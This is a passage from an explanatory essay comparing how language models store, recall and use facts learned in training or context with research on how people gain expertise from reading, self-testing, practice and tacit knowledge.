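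Accuracy has risen quickly since then. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, reported a best result of 57% in April 2026 and 67%, by Claude Fable 5.1, in September. In October it released a revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, without the questions that had become too easy. Fable 5.1 again had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong and left about 10% unanswered or partly answered.

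Gemini 4 Carbon knew less but had the best net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. These two figures imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and only 5% wrongly. A lawyer or a doctor might well prefer it, because a false answer can do more harm than an admission of ignorance. But a low hallucination rate alone proves little. In September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a tiny model that can hardly have known much and must have declined most questions.

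### Missing or out of reach?

When a model gets a fact wrong, the fact may be missing from its weights, or it may be stored there but not recalled in response to the question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell these cases apart, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appears. A model that had stored where the band Oasis played its first gig should be able to continue the passage with the name of the club, the Boardwalk. To test whether the model could recall the fact, they asked it four questions without the passage. Two went in the same direction as the text (where did Oasis first play?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). The model had eight tries at each question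 and had to be right more than half the time on each one.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but failed to directly recall a quarter to a third of them. Storage improved greatly with model size, but recall did not improve in the same way. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the model with 1 billion parameters to 23% in the one with 27 billion.

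Recall was also the main problem with rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 84.6% from the most visited pages but 63.3% from the least visited.

Models recalled more facts when they could write intermediate text before answering, which developers call thinking. In models designed for it, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly. It recovered far fewer of the facts they had not stored, so it seems to work mostly by helping models find facts they have already stored. Even with thinking, the best models failed to recall 11 to 12% of the facts.

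These results support the idea that models take in most of what they read, but Wikipedia is an easy case. Developers probably favour it in training, and other websites repeat much of its content, so even facts from a rarely visited page may appear many times in the training data. A finding reported in only one paper in a small field would appear far less often. Calderon and colleagues caution that their results may not hold outside Wikipedia.

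### Why wording and order matter

Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment helps explain how a model can store a fact without being able to answer a question about it. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. A program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, always giving the facts in the same order. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on all the biographies, and then on questions and answers about half the people. They tested it on the same kinds of questions about the other half.

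After 540 passes through the biographies, the model could reproduce them almost perfectly, but it answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, because the birth date always came right after the name. A model more than five times as large also failed, after 1,350 passes. When the training text instead included five biographies of each person, with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

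The researchers found the reason by training a simple program to read facts off the model's internal numbers at different points in a biography. When the model was trained on one biography per person, the program could barely detect the employer until the words just before it. The model could predict the employer from all the preceding sentences but not from the name alone, and a question supplies only the name. When the model was trained on five varied biographies per person, the program could detect all six facts as soon as the name had appeared.

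Giving only some of the people several biographies also improved the model's answers about the others. When the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into training from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the rest, even when each person had only one biography. The researchers compare this to studying for a test with past exam papers.

The experiment used small models and very uniform texts, but it shows how little repetition can achieve by itself, since hundreds of passes over one version of a text failed to achieve what five varied versions did. It also gives a reason to think synthetic text has some value, because rewording documents, as the K2 Team did, may make old facts easier to recall.

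Even when a language model reads a fact in many wordings, it may be able to recall it only in the order in which it was written. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". They wrote each fact in 30 ways but kept the name and the description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the model could supply the name 96.7% of the time. When the name came first, it could supply the description 50% of the time. When the questions reversed the training order, it scored 0.1% and 0% respectively, and the right name was no more probable than a random one.

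This failure to reverse facts follows from how training works, since a model that has only seen the name first gets no practice in predicting it. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues had some success training on each text a second time in reverse, keeping names intact. They argue that even trillions of tokens don't remove the problem, because most facts are rare, and a fact that appears only a few times may always appear in the same order.

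Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on facts about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. GPT-4's training may have made it less likely to give out personal information, but Llama models without such training showed the same pattern.

The problem is much smaller in recent models, at least for facts on Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse, and thinking reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. When given several answers to choose from, models did no worse on the reversed questions. The team concludes that models learn the connection in both directions but have trouble producing the answer. However, facts on Wikipedia may well appear elsewhere in both orders, so this is a weaker test than Berglund's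 of what a model learns from text that gives a fact in only one order.

### Knowledge that goes unused

Unlike a question about Anya's birthplace, expert work often doesn't make clear which fact it needs. Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Missing vs. Unused Knowledge Hypothesis for Language Model Bottlenecks*. They showed models pairs of American patents that read almost alike but cover different inventions, and asked whether the two patents were the same. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, wrongly answered yes for about 70% of 5,000 pairs.

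To find out whether the model lacked the necessary knowledge or failed to use it, the team had it write six questions about each patent, such as what a component does or what the invention improves. The model then judged the pair again after answering the questions, either on its own or with the help of passages from computer science papers. The questions helped a little even without answers. The model's own answers brought a large improvement, and the papers added a smaller one. This suggests that the model already had much of the knowledge it needed but had failed to use it.

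Wu and colleagues conclude that most of the errors came from knowledge the model had but did not use. This is hard to be sure of, because the right answer was "different" for every pair. Anything that made the model less inclined to answer "same" would therefore have improved its score. Models often lean toward one answer. Mistral 7B, for example, tended to answer yes whether the team asked if the patents were the same or different. The answers based on papers were also longer, averaging 62 words against 38, so their extra benefit may come from detail rather than facts new to the model.

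Model size also matters. Versions of Llama with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters already did well without the papers, but they were not always good at helping smaller models. The 8-billion-parameter model made fewer mistakes with questions from a 1-billion-parameter model than with questions from the largest one. Most of the smallest model's questions asked what something is or what it is for, and the 8-billion-parameter model apparently needed to recall those basics.

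### Training a model on its own study notes

If varied text makes facts easier for a model to use, the model could write that text itself. Lin and colleagues call their version active reading. The model first receives a document and proposes ways to study it. For a historical article it might suggest putting the events on a timeline, and for other material it might suggest paraphrasing, making up questions, drawing analogies or linking the contents to related facts. It then carries out each suggestion, and the text it produces becomes training data. People use similar methods when they study, including testing themselves.

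The team started from Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on 3,449 obscure questions whose answers are on Wikipedia, and on questions about companies' financial reports. They trained versions of the model on the relevant documents in different ways, each time adding some general text so that it would not lose other abilities. The percentages of correct answers were:

| What the model received | Wikipedia questions | Finance questions |
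|---|---|---|
| No extra material | 7% | 6% |
| Training on the original documents, repeated | 16% | 10% |
| Training on paraphrases | 26% | 18% |
| Training on generated questions and answers | 48% | 17% |
| Training on active reading | 63% | 27% |
| Training on active reading aimed at the type of test | 66% | 25% |
| The right documents in its context window, no extra training | 66% | 44% |

Active reading produced about four times as many correct answers on the Wikipedia questions as plain repetition of the same documents. Knowing the type of test in advance made little difference, so the method wasn't just preparing the model for that test. Paraphrases and generated questions stopped helping much as the team produced more of them, while active reading was still improving after 4 billion words. Lin and colleagues think this is because active reading's output is more diverse.

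This is an inefficient way to study. The Wikipedia documents in the test made up about 0.1% of the site, or about 6,000 articles, so four billion words comes to nearly 700,000 words of study material per article. A person would need about 47 hours to read that much, and would expect to know an encyclopedia article very well after studying it for that long.

The model also recalled less as the team gave it more to learn. Scores on the original questions fell substantially when the team added up to 16 times as many Wikipedia articles to the training material, which was still under 2% of the site. Raising the learning rate and including a larger share of general text mostly solved this. The team then applied active reading to all of Wikipedia, turning 6 million articles into 1 trillion tokens. The resulting model had only 8 billion parameters, but beat the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on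 factual questions. So with enough computing, a better method of study can make up for a model being much smaller.

### Weights or context window?

The last row of the table shows that a model can do as well or better with the documents in its context window. On the finance questions, many of which require calculation or reasoning, this did much better than active reading. A model seems able to do more with a text in its context window than with the same text in its weights.

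Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two directly, mostly with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They gave it facts it could not have met before, either through extra training or in its context window, and tested which conclusions it could draw:

- **Reversals.** The team reused Berglund's invented celebrities. After training in one direction, the model scored close to zero in the other. With the same sentences in its context window, it was nearly perfect.
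- **Syllogisms.** Given "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon", the model should conclude that all troff are yomp. Training on such sentences brought it somewhat above chance, and having them in the context window worked much better.
- **New categories.** The team built an imaginary world of 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words throughout. For some categories the model learned only which larger group they belonged to and had to work out the rest. This remained difficult, and the context window helped very little.

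Training alone did allow some reversals in the imaginary world, unlike with the celebrities. Other facts in the text may have helped. Reading that eagles have wings, for instance, gives a model another reason to connect them with birds. The reversal problem may therefore be smaller for a well-documented subject, where each fact is related to many others, than for a list of isolated facts.

The context window also has limits. The team included only one in eight documents from the largest sets because the model performed worse as the amount of text grew. Someone also has to choose which documents to include. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval greatly reduced a model's dependence on repeated mentions in training, but only when the search turned up a relevant document.

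Lampinen and colleagues also combined the two. They put the training documents in a model's context window, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and conclusions that follow from several documents together, and added these to the training data. A model trained on the enlarged set did much better, and in many cases better than one with the documents in its context window. The reasoning still happened in the context window, but training stored the results in the weights, so the model could use them without the documents.

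Without a step like this, the model loses both the documents and any conclusions it reached about them when the window closes. If it spent an hour working out why two clinical trials had conflicting results, it would have to start again the next day.

### Lasting memory

Commercial assistants deal with this mostly by keeping notes outside the model. ChatGPT and Claude can save information from earlier conversations, and their software places some of it in the context window when a new conversation starts. Systems that work on long tasks often write notes to files and reread them later. As far as developers have disclosed, the weights do not change from one conversation to the next.

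A user can read and delete notes, and the model can reason with them as flexibly as with any other text in its context window. But notes omit details, and the software has to retrieve them at the right moment. A detail that seemed unimportant at the time may later remind a doctor of an old case, but a written summary of the case would probably have left it out.

Updating the weights would be closer to how a person learns, and the methods of Lin and Lampinen show that it can work. Doing it continually is harder. Each update risks damaging other abilities, so developers would have to keep testing the model. They would also need separate weight changes for each customer. A hospital, for example, would not want its patients' details in weights that everyone uses.

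To get the fifty papers on a rare disease into a model's weights, a hospital would also have to pay for a lot of training. At the rate Lin and colleagues used for Wikipedia articles, the model would first have to write more than 30 million words about the papers, a hundred times their length.

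## How do people become experts, and what does reading contribute?

A specialist who studies fifty papers on a rare disease will remember some of what she read, but that alone doesn't make her good at treating it. Psychologists have measured what people gain from reading, testing themselves, doing exercises and practising for years. Reading helps a great deal with vocabulary, comprehension and general knowledge, but much less with learning to solve problems.

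### What people gain from reading more

How much someone has read is hard to measure, because reading is respectable and many people overstate how much they do. In the 1980s Keith Stanovich and colleagues addressed this problem with a checklist that mixes real authors or book titles with invented ones. People tick the ones they recognise and lose points for ticking invented ones. The score measures print exposure, or how much contact a person has had with books. The checklist seems to work, since children whose diaries show more reading also score higher.

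In 2011 Suzanne Mol and Adriana Bus pooled 99 studies of print exposure, with 7,669 participants from toddlers to university students. Mol's thesis *To read or not to read* (2010), which contains this analysis, reports that print exposure accounted for 12% of the differences in spoken-language skills among children who had not yet started school, 13% among primary pupils, 19% among middle-school pupils, 30% among high-school students and 34% among university students. These percentages are squared correlations, so the correlation rose from about 0.35 to 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect match.

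*Het belang van voorlezen en zelf lezen voor kinderen en adolescenten* (Mol, 2022) repeated the analysis with studies published since 2009. In 32 studies of 4,965 pupils aged 6 to 18, print exposure had a correlation of 0.34 with vocabulary and 0.41 with reading comprehension. Psychologists would call these correlations strong, although they explain only about 12% of the differences between pupils in vocabulary and 17% in comprehension. The update did not confirm the 2011 finding that the relationship grows stronger with age. That finding may still be right, because only eight of the newer studies covered secondary schools and none covered universities, but it is less certain than it looked in 2011.

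One reason to expect growth is that people who have already read a lot can learn more from the same page. Mol cites a meta-analysis of twenty experiments in which pupils learned about one in seven of the unfamiliar words they met in a text. The share rose with age, from about one in twelve for eight-year-olds to one in three for 18-year-olds.

Knowledge of the subject helps in the same way. In 1988 Recht and Leslie gave schoolchildren a passage about a baseball game. Poor readers who knew a lot about baseball remembered it better than good readers who knew little. In 1993 Stanovich and Cunningham found that how much American college students had read predicted how much they knew about the world, even after accounting for their grades and ability test scores. This is good evidence that readers who read more know more, at least among people.

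### Cause or consequence?

These correlations don't show how much of the benefit comes from the reading itself. Children who read well enjoy it more and so read more, and parents who own many books may help their children in other ways too. In the studies that Mol pooled, researchers gave the checklist and the language tests at about the same time, so they could not tell whether the reading or the language skill came first.

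Mol describes a Finnish study that followed 200 children from age 5 to 15. In the early school years, children's reading skill predicted their amount of reading better than their amount of reading predicted their skill. But nine-year-olds whose parents said they read more were better readers in secondary school. Mol suggests that children need a basic level of skill before reading for pleasure starts to improve it.

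Experiments would give a clearer answer, but their results are mixed. In 2000 the National Reading Panel, an American expert group, found only 14 usable studies of programmes that encouraged pupils to read more, three of which reported clear gains. Mol objects that the panel did not check whether the pupils had lacked opportunities to read, and a programme can do little for a child who already reads every evening.

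Giving books to families with infants seems to help more. Willenberg and Bus (2020) pooled 44 studies of three large programmes that do this. The programmes improved the home literacy environment by 0.31 standard deviations, and children later showed more interest in reading and scored higher on literacy-related skills. Infants can't read the books, so the benefit depends on adults who read to them and talk with them.

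So reading probably causes some of the gain in vocabulary and comprehension, though less than the raw correlations suggest. The checklists also contain mostly fiction. They measure the reading that makes someone literate and well informed, and a high score is little evidence that someone has read the literature of a profession.

### Reading again or recalling

Students often study by rereading. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, compared this with trying to recall the text. They gave 120 undergraduates two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters, each containing 30 ideas. The students read each passage for seven minutes. They then reread one for another seven minutes, and spent seven minutes writing down whatever they could remember of the other. Nobody told them what they had got wrong or left out.

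On a final test five minutes later, the students recalled 81% of the ideas in the passage they had reread and 75% of those in the passage they had tried to recall. After two days the order had reversed, with 54% for rereading and 68% for recall. After a week the figures were 42% and 56%.

A second experiment, with 180 students, stretched the contrast. Each student learned one passage over four periods and used each period either to read or to write down what they remembered:

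| What students did in the four periods | Average number of readings | Recalled after five minutes | Recalled after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read in all four | 14.2 | 83% | 40% |
| Read in three, then recalled once | 10.3 | 78% | 56% |
| Read in one, then recalled three times | 3.4 | 71% | 61% |

The first group had read the passage about four times as often as the last group but remembered a third less of it a week later. Its members had also been the most confident that they would remember the passage. Rereading makes a text feel familiar, and it is easy to mistake that familiarity for knowing the text.

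Part of the gap in the second experiment may come from a difference in study time. Each reading period lasted five minutes and each recall period ten, so the last group worked for 35 minutes and the first group for 20. Time can't explain the gap in the first experiment, where both activities took seven minutes and recall still came out 14 percentage points ahead after a week.

The more serious limit is that the final test was the same task the recall groups had practised, which Roediger and Karpicke mention as one possible explanation of their result. Their students reproduced short factual passages and did not have to apply what they had read to a new problem. The basic effect is sound, though. Yang, Luo and colleagues pooled 222 classroom studies in 2021 and found that quizzes raised later test scores by about half a standard deviation.

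Pretraining a language model resembles self-testing more than rereading, because the model predicts each token before the training program corrects it. But pretraining only tests whether the model can continue the text, and Allen-Zhu and Li's models could do that almost perfectly while failing most questions about the people the text described.

### Exercises, pages and lectures

Remembering a chapter is only part of learning a subject, and most courses also set exercises. Koedinger, McLaughlin and colleagues (2015), in *Learning is Not a Spectator Sport*, used records from a free online psychology course to see which activities were associated with better results. The course offered video lectures, pages of text and interactive exercises that gave hints and corrected mistakes. Of the 27,720 people who registered, 1,154 took the final exam. The main analysis covers the 939 exam takers who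 had signed up for the version with exercises.

The researchers used a program that searches for cause-and-effect diagrams consistent with the correlations in the data. In the diagram it produced, students who were one standard deviation above average in exercises done scored 0.44 standard deviations higher on the quizzes, controlling for what they knew at the start. The figure was about 0.065 each for reading and watching videos. Students spent about 22 hours on the exercises and 25 on the reading, so extra time does not explain why the figure for exercises was higher.

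This is the source of the claim that doing is six times as effective as reading, but the same diagram contains a link that makes reading look better. Students who read more also did more exercises, with a coefficient of 0.39. If reading led them to the exercises, its total effect on quiz scores would be:

$$0.065 + 0.39 \times 0.44 \approx 0.24$$

That is more than half the effect of doing. The comparison also favored the exercises, because the quiz questions came from the same materials' question banks. On the final exam, which the professor wrote, students who did many exercises but little reading or watching averaged 26.7 out of 40. Those who did a lot of all three averaged 28.7, and those who did little of any averaged about 23.

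Keen students may do more exercises and also learn more for other reasons. Koedinger and colleagues tested this in 2016 with more than 12,500 students in four courses, and again found that doing exercises had about a sixfold advantage over reading. The exercises a student did in a unit predicted results in that unit best, whereas they should have predicted results in every unit about equally well if keenness were the whole explanation. That pattern makes a causal effect more likely, though only an experiment that assigned students to read or to do exercises could settle the question.

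Experiments on university teaching come closer to that, but they compare active classes with lectures. *Active learning increases student performance in science, engineering, and mathematics* (Freeman, Eddy and colleagues, 2014) pooled 225 studies of undergraduate courses. In active courses, students spent at least some class time solving problems, discussing questions or filling in worksheets. Their exam scores were 0.47 standard deviations higher than those of students in lecture courses, enough to move an average student from the 50th to the 68th percentile. The failure rate was 21.8% in active courses and 33.8% in lecture courses.

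The advantage did not seem to depend much on the quality of the studies. It was 0.51 in the 16 comparisons with random assignment or a similarly strict design. The active methods ranged from a few questions in a lecture to courses with no lectures at all, and Freeman and colleagues lacked the data to work out how much activity is best. The teachers had volunteered to use these methods, so reluctant colleagues might see smaller gains with them. Students in both kinds of course could read the textbook at home, so these results concern what to do in addition to reading.

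### What experts notice

Someone can know every rule of a field and still not see which one applies to a case. The classic evidence is a 1973 chess study in which William Chase and Herbert Simon showed positions for five seconds to a master, a good club player and a beginner, then asked each to rebuild them from memory. When the positions came from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did no better than the others.

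The master therefore relied on recognising familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembering each group as one item, rather than on a better memory in general. Simon and Gilmartin later estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 such patterns. Chase and Simon tested only three players. Gobet and Simon combined many later studies in 1996 and found that strong players keep a small advantage even on random boards. Masters know so many patterns that they will recognise a few in any arrangement of pieces.

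Recognition also matters in subjects that people learn largely from textbooks. In 1981 Chi, Feltovich and Glaser asked eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates to sort 24 textbook problems into groups. The undergraduates put problems with ramps together and problems with springs together. The doctoral students grouped problems by the principle needed to solve them, so a ramp problem and a spring problem could go in the same group if both called for conservation of energy.

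The undergraduates had just finished a mechanics course and had met the principle, but they had not learned to recognise a problem that called for it. Koedinger and colleagues think most human expertise is tacit knowledge of the cues for when to use what one knows. A textbook can give such cues for simple cases ("if there is no friction, consider energy"), but real cases contain many details, most of them irrelevant.

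Reading still helps players build these patterns, at least in chess. In a 2005 study, Charness, Tuffiash and colleagues asked two large groups of tournament players how they had spent their time on the game. Hours of serious solitary study predicted their ratings better than hours of tournament play or lessons. Grandmasters had done about 5,000 hours of it in their first ten years of serious play, nearly five times as many as intermediate players. Much of this study involves books of published games, which serious players use to test themselves rather than simply read. A player covers the next move, decides what she would play, and then compares her choice with the master's, which gives her feedback on the kind of decisions she will face in a game.

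### How much does practice explain?

K. Anders Ericsson, a psychologist, spent most of his career studying how people become experts. He used the term deliberate practice for tasks designed, usually by a teacher, to improve a particular weakness, with full concentration, quick feedback and many repetitions. Playing for fun or doing one's job does not count. In 1993 he, Krampe and Tesch-Römer compared three groups of ten violin students in Berlin. By the age of 18, the best had practised alone for an average of about 7,400 hours, good students for 5,300 and future music teachers for 3,400. The three researchers argued that differences in practice explain most differences in performance, even among the very best. The popular rule that expertise takes 10,000 hours misstates their results. Ericsson pointed out that this was only the average for the best violinists at age 20, and that many of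 them had not reached it.

Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald tested the broader claim in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 88 studies and about 11,000 people. They worked out how much of the difference in performance went with differences in accumulated practice:

| Field | Share of differences explained by practice |
|---|---|
| Games | 26% |
| Music | 21% |
| Sports | 18% |
| Education | 4% |
| Professions | less than 1% |

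A 2018 correction changed these figures by at most about two percentage points, and they remain far below what Ericsson's argument implied. Macnamara and colleagues concluded that practice matters but that other things, perhaps including ability and starting age, must matter a great deal too.

Ericsson replied that most of the studies had not measured deliberate practice. They had counted group sessions, competitions, ordinary work and tasks that no teacher had designed. In 2019 he and Harwell reanalysed the studies that they thought met his definition. In these, practice explained 29% of the differences, or 61% after a correction for measurement error. That large correction rests on assumptions about how badly people remember hours of practice from years ago. Critics complained that Ericsson's definition had shifted over time, since some of his earlier work counted practice that students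 had designed for themselves.

The same year, Macnamara and Maitra repeated the violin study with 39 students, using interviewers who did not know each student's group. The least accomplished group had again practised much less, about 6,000 hours by age 20 compared with about 11,000 for the other two groups. But the best violinists had not practised more than the good ones. Practice explained 26% of the differences in the new data, compared with 48% in Ericsson's original data. Practice therefore seems to distinguish serious musicians from less serious ones better than the best from the very good.

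Güllich, Barth, Hambrick and Macnamara reviewed the careers of top scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players in *Science* in December 2025. The people who were exceptional when young and those who became world-class as adults were mostly different people. Those who excelled young had practised one discipline intensively from early on, while those who became world-class as adults had progressed more slowly, with less practice in their own discipline and more in others. These findings concern a tiny elite, and people may become competent accountants or nurses in a different way. But even at the top, extra hours in one field don't reliably predict who will be best.

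The figure for professions doesn't show that doctors or engineers can do without practice. The share of differences that practice explains depends on how much the people in a study differ. If every surgeon in a sample has done thousands of operations, practice can explain little of the difference between them, even though none of them could operate without it. There were also few studies of professions, and performance at work is hard to score. The low figure for education also calls for caution, because an hour of study can mean anything from solving hard problems to rereading highlighted notes.

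### How quickly people learn from practice

Software that records every answer a student gives can measure practice more precisely than counting hours. Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues used such records in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (2023), with 1.3 million observations from 27 datasets covering mathematics, science and language courses from primary school to university. They broke each course into small pieces of knowledge, such as how to find the area of a circle, and counted each problem that required a piece as one opportunity to practise it.

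Students had usually read an explanation or heard a lecture before they began practicing. They were right about 65% of the time on their first attempt, and each further practice opportunity raised this by roughly 2.5 percentage points. A typical student needed about seven opportunities to reach 80%, the study's threshold for mastery. The 65% includes lucky guesses and whatever students knew before the course, so the explanation or lecture contributed less than that. Even so, instruction evidently gets students a good part of the way to mastery, though they still need practice to reach it.

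Surprisingly, nearly all students gained a similar amount from each practice opportunity. But some started much further ahead than others, and the half with more initial knowledge needed roughly four opportunities to reach mastery, while the other half needed about thirteen. Koedinger and Carvalho's team concluded that almost anyone could learn these subjects given good practice conditions and enough opportunities.

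This evidence has limits. The statistical model pulls uncertain estimates for individual students towards the average, which may hide some real differences. It also measures learning per opportunity rather than per minute, so a student who spends five minutes on each problem can count as learning as fast as one who spends thirty seconds. Finally, the courses used carefully designed exercises with immediate feedback, whereas a junior lawyer may wait years to find out whether a contract she drafted holds up in court.

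Seven opportunities per piece of knowledge is still far fewer than language models receive. But expertise in a profession may involve many thousands of pieces, including all the cues that nobody has listed. This is one reason expertise takes years to develop, even though people learn each piece quickly.

### What a person's reading predicts

Experts who gain experience without reading can fall behind. In 2005, Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai reviewed 62 studies that related doctors' knowledge or quality of care to their age or years in practice. In more than half of the studies, older or more experienced doctors did worse on every measure. The reviewers suspected that many had stopped updating what they learned in training. The studies did not measure how much the doctors read, but long practice had not kept their knowledge current, and reading new research is one of the few ways to do that.

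How much someone has read is a fair guide to their vocabulary, how well they will understand the next text, and how much they know about the world, but a much weaker guide to whether they will choose the right principle for an unfamiliar problem. Even a strong correlation between reading and skill among professionals would be hard to interpret, because a cardiologist who reads many papers usually sees many patients too, so her reading partly reflects her practice. A language model's reading doesn't reflect any practice of its own, so we can't use the relationship between reading and skill in people to predict how skilled a model will be.

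## Can reading about a task teach someone to do it?

People can cook a new dish from a recipe, but they can't learn to swim just by reading a book. Text teaches best when the reader already has the basic skills the task needs, and when it contains examples of the task done well. Language models learn about practical work largely from text, so their ability to do it depends a lot on what people write down.

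### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1946 that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts about it. He imagined a good chess player who teaches a bad one every rule and maxim he can think of. The bad player memorises them all and still plays badly. Ryle thought this player lacks an ability that another maxim wouldn't give him.

Ryle also gave a logical argument that people must be able to do some things intelligently without consulting a fact. Suppose that acting intelligently always required calling a relevant fact to mind first. A chess player can do this badly by thinking of the wrong maxim. To choose the right one intelligently, she would first have to recall a fact about choosing maxims, and before that another fact, and so on forever.

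Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that know-how is knowledge of facts. On their account, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows that a particular way of riding is a way for her to ride. They avoid Ryle's regress by pointing out that people use knowledge without calling it to mind, as when someone turns a doorknob while thinking about something else.

An obvious objection is that Hannah could watch a cyclist, know that this is a way for her to ride, and still fall off when she tries. Stanley and Williamson answer that she must also grasp the fact in a practical way, as something to do. Critics complain that grasping a fact in this way is just having the ability Ryle described.

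The two theories make fairly similar predictions about learning from text. Ryle would expect many readers to end up like the bad chess player. Stanley and Williamson can easily explain why a cook who already knows how to chop and fry gains know-how as soon as she reads a recipe, because on their account she has learned a fact. But they would also expect a reader who can't grasp the fact in a practical way to fail. So the dispute doesn't settle how much a language model can learn from text. Ryle's example does suggest a good test, which is to give a learner the rules, check that it can state them, and then see how well it plays.

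### What practitioners leave unwritten

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, which he summed up in the 1960s as "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side. Polanyi's rule was that, for a given lean, the curvature of the turn should be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists roughly follow this rule without having heard of it. A beginner who memorises it will still fall off, because nobody can do the calculation in time and the rule leaves out other things that matter.

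The sociologist Harry Collins found a different kind of tacit knowledge in the early 1970s, when he studied British laboratories trying to copy a new type of gas laser, the TEA laser. Articles about the laser were available, but none of these laboratories got one working from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had all been in touch with people who had built one. Contact with a go-between who had not built one did not help.

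*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives one reason why a laser built from its circuit diagram could fail. The laser needed a heavy capacitor, about the size of a car battery, connected to its top electrode. Anyone working from the diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which required a long wire. The laser would then not work, because it depends on very quick pulses and a long wire has too much inductance, meaning that it resists sudden changes in current. Laboratories with working lasers hung the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode, which kept the wire short. Some people copied the frame without understanding why it mattered.

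Physicists later wrote this knowledge down. It had been missing from the articles because nobody had realised that the length of the wire needed mentioning. Other knowledge goes unwritten because people keep it secret, or because an expert doesn't know what a beginner needs to hear. A language model trained after someone has described the problem can warn a user about the wire. So this kind of tacit knowledge mostly puts models at a disadvantage in new fields, where the important tricks are not yet in print. Collins and Thorne add that there will always be unwritten tricks, because research keeps producing new ones.

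A human body can't use Polanyi's written rule, although a robot with fast sensors might. Other knowledge is harder to put into writing. Collins thinks the hardest kind is what he calls collective tacit knowledge, which people pick up by belonging to a group. The right way to greet someone, for instance, depends on who they are, what has just happened and what people currently find funny. A written list of rules would always leave out some situations and would soon be out of date.

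### Talking like a specialist

Collins later spent decades among physicists who try to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space produced by events such as colliding black holes. He never did the physics himself, but he learned to discuss it with them. He calls this ability interactional expertise.

Collins tested it in an experiment published in 2006. A specialist set seven questions about the field, none of which needed calculation, and Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered them. Nine researchers in the field then compared the answers and tried to pick out the physicist. Seven could not decide, and the other two chose Collins.

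The test was small, and mathematical questions would have exposed him. But it shows that someone can learn to discuss a field at a specialist's level without ever working in it. So good answers are weak evidence of practical ability, in people as well as in language models.

Collins learned by talking to physicists, and he doubts that reading could have replaced those conversations. Someone who knows a field only from its papers can't easily tell which ones specialists take seriously. He and Thorne now make the same argument about language models.

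They base it on an earlier study in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper criticising the standard detectors, which send laser light through long tubes with the air pumped out. The paper's author was a physics professor, and one respondent said, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." But the physicists decided to ignore it. Most of them had never heard of the author or the journal. The author had achieved little, and he and a small circle mainly cited each other. The paper also belonged to a tradition of attacks on relativity that physicists had long stopped discussing. They reacted to subtle features of its style as well. Collins adds that their training had taught them where to direct their attention.

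Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mostly by talking in small groups of people who trust each other. Language models have no access to these conversations, so they will probably be unreliable on new and disputed work, where little has been published.

But many of the physicists' reasons draw on facts that are recorded in writing. A model with access to a citation database could look up the journal, the author's record and who cites whom. Published physics also shows that attacks on relativity went out of fashion long ago. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might arrive at similar criteria from written sources. They object that it is hard to say how much self-citation is too much, and note that their own paper cites Collins many times. They also say that relying on statistics would rule out every radical idea. That worry is fair, but dismissing papers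 by authors the physicists have never heard of would rule out most outsiders too, and some of the physicists admitted that they might be missing an unknown Einstein.

Some of the talk is also written down. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages as conversation when the people involved have already met, though these sit in private accounts where developers can't normally train on them. Other talk is public, including recorded lectures with transcripts, published referees' reports, arguments on blogs, and the interviews that Collins quotes in his books. The share of a field's talk that this covers is hard to estimate and probably varies a lot. People are more careful in public, so remarks such as "nobody believes that group's results" are likely to be rare there.

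A laboratory could also give its own messages to a model to read. Researchers have begun to study whether a model would learn much from such messages. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* page describes a set of 405 tasks in which a model has to work from everyday messages, fragmented notes and records of what people did.

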